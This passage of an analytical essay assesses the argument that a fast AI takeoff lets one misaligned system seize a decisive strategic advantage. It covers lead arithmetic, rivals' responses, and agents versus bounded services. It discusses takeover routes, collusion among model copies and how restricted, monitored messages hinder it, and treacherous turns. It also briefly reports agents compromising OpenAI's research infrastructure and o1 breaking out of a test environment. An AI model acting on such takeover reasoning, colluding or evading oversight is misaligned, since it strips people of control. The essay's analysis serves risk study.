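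The simulations are more informative about safeguards. When Luuk made agents wait for authorisation at ten important steps in the digital setting, the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary researcher fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The same wait lengthens a fast worker's task by a larger proportion than a slow worker's. A mandatory delay before anyone can give orders to a laboratory or a power grid might therefore slow a superintelligence considerably, provided it can't get around the delay.

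Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can run at computer speed and an agent might acquire both knowledge and control quickly. This exception is large for an argument about takeoff because AI research is mostly digital. The simulated agents also never become more intelligent, so the simulations can't show whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Luuk's case applies mainly after T1, when an AI is already superintelligent but may need new physical technology to act on its goals. If developing that technology took a year, people would have an extra year to respond, but only if they knew they needed to. They might not have that year if the AI could achieve its goals through computer networks.

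But AI research has slow tests too. A company can check a small change to its code in minutes, but testing an idea in a leading model may require a training run that lasts months and uses a large share of the company's chips. Luuk notes that digital systems with long testing delays may not allow the fast loop. How far a software explosion could go therefore depends partly on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

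### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) is the most detailed published account of automated research inside a company. It reports that OpenAI's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. These figures measure how long the agents ran, which may be a poor guide to how much they discovered.

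Success rates are better evidence of what agents can do. OpenAI published some in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its finding that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models.

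The rates are rising quickly, but the work that isn't automated limits how much research as a whole speeds up. If AI did 46% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go 1.9 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The largest gains would therefore come near the end of automation, so a modest speed-up now could be followed by a very large one. A few tasks that are hard to automate could also limit the overall speed-up.

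According to OpenAI's September post, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a more important limit as others disappear. Some of these limits reflect what agents can't yet do and may soon go away, but others are choices about supervision, which a company afraid of losing a race could abandon without any technical advance.

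Speed depends more on the results of research than on the hours that go into it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. His statement removes one reason to doubt a software explosion, which is that progress might come almost entirely from more chips. It doesn't show that the same progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers still used a great deal of computing power to find and test those algorithms.

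The most striking sign of acceleration is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, analysed figures for 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). OpenAI's logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

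An intelligence explosion would produce a break of this kind, but so would other causes. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep fall mostly reflects human research whose results arrived late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports part of this account by noting that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artifact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

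Loss is an incomplete guide to capability because it leaves out the training that comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A break in loss might also not appear in what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

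AI capabilities have accelerated before. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), noticed that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up may have come later because it adopted the same training method as OpenAI later. Many people credited coding agents instead, but OpenAI's speed-up came before agents were good enough to explain it.

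A feedback loop with a return above 1 should produce repeated accelerations, even without growth in chips. A new training method, or a backlog of old ideas, could produce one acceleration and then a steady trend. The evidence up to December 2026 doesn't yet distinguish between these possibilities, but it does make it hard to argue that AI is of little use in AI research. Success rates that double or more in seven months also give little reason to expect that the remaining tasks will need humans for long. METR's testers report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. If that continues, outsiders might recognise an explosion only after much of it was over.

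### How fast a takeoff would have to be

People can respond to some dangers much more quickly than to others. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A company that notices a problem and wants to stop can therefore act even during a short takeoff.

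Stopping one project doesn't necessarily slow the rest. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

Governments are usually slower, though not always. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. But the US CARES Act became law in March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. The time needed for an attack varies as much. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used a hacking tool that had leaked about four weeks earlier, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 took more than two years to prepare.

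| What people might do | Time needed | Possible in 10 days? | Possible in 6 months? | Possible in 3 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an emergency law | 2 weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mount a cyberattack with a leaked tool | 4 weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train a new leading model | 3 months | No | Twice | About 12 times |
| Carry out a large terrorist plot | over 2 years | No | No | Yes |
| Pass an AI law by ordinary procedure | over 3 years | No | No | No |

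These times come from past cases, and AI could shorten several of them. It would probably shorten the preparation of a cyberattack more than a parliamentary debate, since writing code is easier to automate than getting legislators to agree. Politicians also start work on a law only after they recognise the danger, whereas an attacker can start as soon as a useful model is available.

A ten-day takeoff would fully meet the argument's Speed condition. Nobody could pass a law or train a corrected model in that time, and few people could plan and carry out an attack from scratch. But a takeoff this fast also has the least support, because it would have to happen without waiting for the three-month training cycle. A six-month takeoff fits the 2025 estimates much better. It would be too fast for ordinary legislation, but would leave time for an emergency law, two new generations of models and a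 serious cyberattack. At that speed, people would fail to respond only if they didn't notice the takeoff or refused to act, and lack of time would no longer rule out misuse.

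## When a lead becomes decisive

A six-month takeoff would give rival projects, as well as governments, time to act. According to the Concentration premise, one project or system would still get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. This would require a lead of weeks or months to become a large gap in ability, and that gap to become power over everyone else.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage broadly. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test that is easier to apply. The holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon that killed 99% of humanity might therefore give a decisive advantage to terrorists but not to a democracy, which would never use it. By this test, a misaligned AI has more options than any government because it may be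 willing to do things that no government would.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) sets a condition for when the holder's use of its advantage would produce a singleton. A single agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A moral code that everyone follows and enforces could also qualify. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, and that a good one could prevent arms races. A bad one would be hard to escape, since no neighbouring state could overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or set it a better example. This is partly why defenders of the argument expect a failure to be permanent.

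### From a lead in time to a lead in ability

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one *L* weeks behind the other, and ability doubles every *d* weeks. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as able as the follower.

| Lead | Doubling every 13 weeks | Doubling every 4 weeks | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 13 weeks | 2 times | 9.5 times | 8,192 times |
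| 39 weeks | 8 times | 861 times | 550 billion times |

Forethought estimates that effective computing power was recently doubling about every three months, so the first column roughly reflects the pace at the time of that estimate. A lead that matters little at that pace could become enormous in an intelligence explosion.

These are multiples of effective computing power, and a project's ability to win a war doesn't grow in proportion to it. Forethought estimates that a factor of 8,192 equals about 1.2 jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. For that lead to be decisive, slightly more than one such jump, somewhere above human level, would have to let an AI overpower its nearest rival. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels and suggest that an AI at level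 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not at level 29.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect any gap to keep growing once AI does the research, until even a small lead is insurmountable. Its 2025 preprint quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. But the relative gap grows only if the growth rate rises or the leader improves faster than the follower. If both projects double their ability every week, a leader who starts 13 weeks ahead stays 8,192 times as capable as the follower.

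A project can also pull ahead without a head start. Suppose two projects begin on the same day with the same software, but one has twice as many chips and so doubles its capability every week, while the other doubles its capability every two weeks. After 13 weeks, the first project is about 90 times as capable as the second. The number of chips each project controls may therefore matter as much as which project reaches a milestone first.

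### When followers catch up

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading project and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. It also predicts that explosive growth will eventually level off. If both projects reach the same limit, the rival can catch up.

In the following example, a project's ability doubles every 13 weeks until its takeoff begins and every week after that. The leader's takeoff begins in week 0 and the follower's in week 13. Both stop improving after a gain of twelve orders of magnitude (about 40 doublings), which is Forethought's estimate for software.

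| Week | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1 | 8,192 times |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 134 million | 8,192 times |
| 46 | 1.1 trillion | 8.6 billion | 128 times |
| 53 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | none |

The follower reaches every level 13 weeks after the leader, however fast both are improving. The leader's advantage ends sooner if progress hits its limit at a lower level. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software progress slows after about three orders of magnitude. With that limit, the leader would stop improving around week 10 and the follower would catch up around week 23.

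So the leader has to use its advantage before the follower catches up. If it spent its 13-week lead just selling its AI to customers, the follower would soon match it. It could instead sabotage the follower's data centres, buy up the supply of chips, or persuade a government to shut the other project down. Bostrom similarly wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. A project that did this would make its lead permanent without having to conquer anybody first.

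The limit may not be fully shared, either. Two projects with equally good software will still differ in ability if one has ten times as many chips. But this advantage is much smaller than the one in the middle of the table, and it would exist without an explosion.

### Kokotajlo's argument about slower takeoffs

In a guest note to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano gave the usual reason for doubting that one project could get far ahead. New technologies normally spread, because a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world and usually gains by selling what it has. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same estimate, a project that spends $100 billion a year would need to become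 only about 100 times as productive. One commenter objected that a project might need to dominate only a small part of the economy, such as the armed forces, and could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano replied that a dominant company was more likely to have its own assets confiscated.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might win even if progress were continuous and spread among many projects. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last three centuries. If AI makes progress 10 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years should be enough, and at 100 times as fast, about four months should be. A project could build up such a lead by using everyone else's published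 ideas and keeping its own secret, without having to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

He later withdrew this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals find ten ideas a year, which gives it a three-year lead. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the leader still has 30 secret ideas, its lead shrinks to 0.3 years. It would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. The lead required for domination also shrinks tenfold, from 30 years to three, so the leader is no closer to dominating its rivals.

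Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. He represents discoveries that everyone can use as a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only a little and the time between the cars shrinks a lot.

The correction matters most if takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution, with most discoveries made outside the leading project, and much less in a software explosion inside one company, where AI would do nearly all the relevant research and the company could keep the results. In an intermediate case, Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

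### Which explosions concentrate power

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion in its analysis of who would control an intelligence explosion. If better software is enough to drive one, the owners of existing chips and algorithms can go ahead without anyone else's help. Most of the chips and leading developers are in the United States, so the explosion would probably happen there. If it were large enough, power could end up with a single company.

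An explosion that also requires better chips would depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could ask for influence in return for their cooperation. If it also requires new chip factories, mining, construction and energy companies become important. Forethought thinks this last case would spread power most widely and give a larger role to countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

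Suppliers have this influence only while the leader needs them and can't take what they have. In Forethought's most rapid scenario, a large software explosion comes first and then greatly speeds up chip design and manufacturing. By the time the leader needed more factories, it might already be far more capable than the countries that owned them. Chips and factories therefore reliably spread power only if software progress slows before anyone gets that far ahead.

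Speed and Concentration are closely related because a software explosion is the best reason to believe either of them. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent therefore makes the argument look weaker than it is. But if software progress stalls, both premises lose most of their support.

### Why an AI might use an advantage that states have not

The United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to take over the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, a preventive nuclear war had respectable supporters, including the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, Bertrand Russell. But it would have meant bombing perhaps 20 Soviet cities. The moral objections and financial cost would have been enormous, and the public might not have supported it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that Eisenhower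 was appalled by the number of deaths such a war would cause.

A superintelligence might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone. This would make a takeover more attractive to governments as well as to a misaligned AI, so it isn't by itself a reason to think misalignment is a greater risk than misuse. Bostrom's other reasons apply more specifically to AI. One is that an AI might value extra resources without limit, and the effect of this is easy to calculate.

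Suppose an actor with an advantage can keep 40% of the world's resources or attack, with an even chance of ending up with everything or nothing. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, attacking is worth 50% of the value of having everything, so it should attack. If value rises only with the square root of resources, keeping the 40% is worth about 63% of that value, compared with 50% for attacking, so it should hold back. People are usually closer to the second case. An AI trying to produce as much of something as possible could be in the first. An AI with modest goals might have little reason to gamble, unless it expected its developers to shut it down or replace it.

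### What rivals could do about it

A rival's easiest response is to steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would keep out the most capable states. They doubt that a company could reach that level within a few months. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

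Theft reduces a lead but may not end it. If ability doubles every week and a rival steals a model that is four weeks old, the leader's advantage falls from 8,192 times to 16 times. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer to build a bomb. Theft also protects people less if the leader's model is misaligned, because the stolen copy will presumably be misaligned too.

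Physical production gives rivals more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view, based on the history of earlier technologies, that AI is unlikely to quickly produce military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. A leader with brilliant designs would still have to manufacture them, and progress in robotics has been fairly slow, so a thirteen-week lead may not be long enough to be decisive.

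An AI might not need its own army. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one commenter cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which a few hundred men began without reinforcements from Europe. Others replied that the Spaniards had much help from disease and local rebels. Kokotajlo thought this made the comparison better, because an AI could advise one side in a human war and be in charge by the end.

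Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it produces a sudden leap in military power and undermines nuclear retaliation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how it might undermine retaliation, by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence made them.

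Fearon's argument is strong when applied to a state that wants to win a nuclear war. It is weaker when applied to a misaligned AI, which might not care if its host country lost its cities, although it would care about losing its power stations and data centres. Retaliation also requires someone to retaliate against. Kokotajlo imagines a company, already controlled by its AIs, taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". An AI that succeeded would have the US nuclear arsenal to protect it.

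Rivals might attack before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman think that a state racing to superintelligence risks war with its adversaries unless they fail to realise what is at stake, can't detect the project, or expect to win the race themselves. Those adversaries might consider a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres less dangerous than waiting. They could plausibly act in time during a six-month takeoff, but in a ten-day takeoff they would need to have prepared the attack already. They would also have to know who was ahead, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Even a successful attack might only delay the leader, because better algorithms would survive the loss of a data centre.

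Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country might not be able to win this way because people might lose control of the leading AI during an intelligence explosion. This is a good objection to racing, but it doesn't count against the argument about misalignment, because in that argument the AI itself has the advantage.

### How large the leads were in late 2026

The leading American AI companies seemed to be close together in capability. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been an open problem since the late 1970s. If one company had been many months ahead in mathematics, it would probably have published much sooner. But one of them could have had a proof for weeks and released it only when it learned that a competitor was about to publish.

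Estimates of China's position varied with the measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3%, the smallest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news, but both figures could be right. If effective computing power doubles every 13 weeks, a nine-month lead means eight times as much of it, or a little over a quarter of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. That difference might barely show in test scores. If effective computing power doubled every week, the same nine-month lead would mean a factor of 550 billion, though the limits of software could make it smaller.

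The gap might not stay at nine months, though. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data and those that come from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, but the division also matters in an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff and keep their discoveries to themselves. A company that stopped selling access to its best models would leave its rivals with much less to distil.

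Other changes could help the followers. A government that believed it was about to lose its independence would spend far more on espionage, and might combine its companies' chips in a single project. In China, such a project could draw on many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong developers there, compared with three leading American ones. Pooling would help most if the followers had good methods but too few chips. But if they had been relying on the leader's models, they could start the takeoff three months behind and end it much further behind.

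## Whether one goal-directed agent must drive the takeoff

The leads described so far belonged to projects, which consist of people and chips as well as AI. The argument about misalignment rests on the Agency premise, that the AI itself would hold the advantage and use it for its own goals. Whether that would happen depends partly on what does the research during a takeoff, which could be one AI that rewrites itself, a large collection of separate tools, or thousands of copies of one model working together.

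### One agent or many services

In the classic picture, a single AI with a goal works out that it could achieve more if it were more intelligent, so it repeatedly redesigns itself. The system that does the research is also the one that gains the advantage, so nobody has to explain why that system acts as an agent.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that such an AI would need many specialised subsystems, and that it would take a lot of trial and error to get them to work together without one dominating or slowing down the rest. The essay gives this as a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but it is also a reason to doubt that the result would behave as one agent.

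In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described an intelligence explosion without a single goal-directed agent driving it. He assumes that AI can eventually automate any task people do, which includes all the tasks that make up AI research. One system need not do them all. One service might develop training algorithms, another might search for better architectures, and a third might design chips. Each would take a request, use limited computing power, return a result and stop. Progress could still be very fast, because better services would help to build the next ones. One service would develop new services, which would give the whole collection the generality that people usually expect from a single mind.

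Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might need superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct that knowledge at the text it is translating. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to generalise the point. Even a superintelligence could have a small goal that ends when the task does, which would give it little reason to gather resources or resist being switched off.

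In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Drexler explains why people expect otherwise. Evolution selected whole animals for survival, so every mental ability an animal has once helped it or its relatives to survive and reproduce. Training selects a model's parameters for doing tasks well, not for the model's own survival. He accepts that models can pick up goal-directed behaviour from human writing, and that some kinds of training could also produce it. But he thinks he needs to show only that some highly capable designs stay under control, whereas his opponents must show that every such design becomes dangerous. That may be the right standard for deciding whether safe superintelligence is possible, but forecasting a takeoff requires predicting which design the winning project would use, and a safer design could exist without being the one chosen.

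### Why people might build agents anyway

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler, replied in *Comments on CAIS* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Developers could let the parts of a system learn their own roles, but then nobody would know what each part did, and the parts would be "services" only in the loose sense that the lobes of the human brain are.

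An overseer also has to decide which services to use for a new problem. Ngo thinks it would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He expects Drexler to answer that the overseer could itself be made of bounded services, in which case they would again disagree about how well such a system would compete.

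Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to think a tool AI would compete badly. One is that an agent can do whatever a tool can by only answering, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. The other is that people are slow, so a human supervisor holds back a fast trading system, just as unautomated tasks hold back research. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

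Drexler thinks this pressure applies mainly to tactical decisions, which companies and armies will hand over to AI because speed matters. He thinks strategic decisions are more important and less urgent, and that people can judge an AI's advice before acting on it. This is plausible at the ordinary pace of business, but less so in a fast takeoff. Suppose a company does 90 days of research between major decisions and its managers spend seven days on each decision, so deciding takes up 7% of the time. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, deciding takes up 44% of the time. If AI makes it a hundred times as fast, deciding takes up 89%, and the company is only about twelve times as fast as before. A rival that let its AI decide could pull far ahead. Faster research therefore makes Agency more likely, because a project then loses more by keeping people in charge.

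But Gwern uses "agent" broadly. A program that chooses which data to learn from is an agent in his sense, and it could also be a bounded service in Drexler's. Gwern's argument is a good reason to expect AIs that plan and act, but a weaker reason to expect an AI with one lasting goal for the world.

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Nate Soares, 2023) argues that a system has to keep finding ways around obstacles to finish a long task, and that this is what wanting something means in a behavioural sense. One commenter objected that he could plan the destruction of the world without wanting to carry it out. Another replied that the question was whether anything could do such work without wanting anything at all. That reply is fair, but a system could meet this condition by wanting only to finish a proof, for as long as the proof takes. The Agency premise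 requires a goal that outlasts the task, or a task so large that taking over the world would help with it.

Even an AI with a small goal may use drastic methods. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. It adds that companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a mostly sympathetic guide, says that Drexler writes little about when people would want agents. By 2026 the leading companies were building general models and running them as agents, much as his critics expected. Most of those agents still worked on finite tasks set by people, which is closer to Drexler's picture.

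### Ten thousand copies of one model

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, falls between the two pictures. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that this can happen, about 88 hours after staff launched the first of them.

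The agents ran on one internal model. Staff divided them into groups whose members could message each other. They asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Staff also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, which would be about three per agent per hour if that group had sent them all.

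Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents planned and carried out days of difficult research, so long and open-ended work doesn't require a single agent. But people chose the problem and decided when to move agents, and they replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through, so no one system lasted from beginning to end. Copies of the same model also worked towards contradictory conclusions because they had opposing instructions, which suggests that each copy's goal came largely from its prompt.

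People made only a few decisions during those 88 hours, though, and an AI already helped merge the groups' ideas. A company in a hurry could let an AI make the remaining decisions too, which would create something like Ngo's overseer.

### Shared faults and failed coordination

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so a flaw that training leaves in one is in all of them. Suppose each of 10,000 AIs has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it turn against its developers. If different teams built them all independently, about 100 would be flawed, and the other 9,900 could help catch them. If they are all copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of flawed AIs is the same, but if the copies are flawed, there are no sound ones to help catch them. Bounded services lose much of their safety in the same way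 if they all run on one model.

Copies that share a flaw won't necessarily share a plan. They have different instructions and see different information, so the flaw may show in only some of them. If it makes each copy care too much about its own task, the copies may compete for computing power instead of working together. A copy that wanted to recruit others would have to reveal its plan to some that might report it. Drexler considers collusion among AIs fragile and easy to disrupt. Developers can make it harder by restricting and monitoring messages, as OpenAI did with its groups. These measures are less effective among copies than among different models, because a copy can predict another copy's answer by considering its own.

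### Whether models' errors add up to a goal

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would pursue one goal consistently, a property he called supercoherence. He pointed out that humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, are "a hot mess" of conflicting and changing aims. In his survey, one group ranked animals, organisations, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent generally seemed less coherent. A reader later suggested that the survey partly measured how complicated something's goals are, which would explain why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google.

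Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to make different ones:

error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would score near 0, and one that failed at random would score near 1.

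The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as random or more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their systematic errors fell much faster than their random ones, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

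The LessWrong user RobertM objected, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that this measure of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that rarely fails can score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, even though it pursues its task very effectively. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Another author defended the main conclusion, arguing that an unintended goal that varied between copies and over time would be much less dangerous than a stable one.

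*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* gives a different explanation for the effect of long reasoning. Some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible, so the result would reflect the questions rather than the models. The models were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that matters most for the argument about takeoff. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the training targets were meaningfully wrong. They expect that if developers train a very capable model towards the wrong target, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink. The experiments don't test that case, which is the one that worries people who believe in Misalignment by default.

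Large numbers of copies could also make erratic models behave consistently. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. The invented figures below apply that rule to a model whose errors are 90% random.

| Answers averaged | Bias² | Variance | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
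| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000009 | 0.1% |

An organisation that pooled the judgements of its AI copies would remove their random mistakes but keep the ones they share. It could look far more like a single agent with a fixed purpose than any of its members does. Pooling works less well for irreversible actions. If each of 10,000 copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious accident on a given day, the organisation will have about ten accidents a day, and outvoting the copies responsible afterwards won't undo them.

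A powerful enough system could be dangerous even if it is incoherent. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that humans constantly sabotage themselves and still decide what happens to gorillas. Good behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of alignment either, because a treacherous turn is possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as AIs become more capable, success on a task becomes weaker evidence that their goals are right. Even if ten thousand agents work diligently on a proof, that gives little indication of what they would do with a decisive strategic advantage.

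### What the argument loses without a single agent

| | One self-modifying agent | Many copies of one model | Bounded services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the direction | The AI | People, until they delegate it | People who request the services |
| Reach of a hidden fault | The whole system | Possibly every copy | One service, unless several share a model |
| Main route to catastrophe | The AI pursues a wrong goal | A shared wrong goal, or accidents | Harmful requests, or services that please people at their expense |
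| Support for Agency | Strong | Depends on whether the copies share a lasting goal | Weak |

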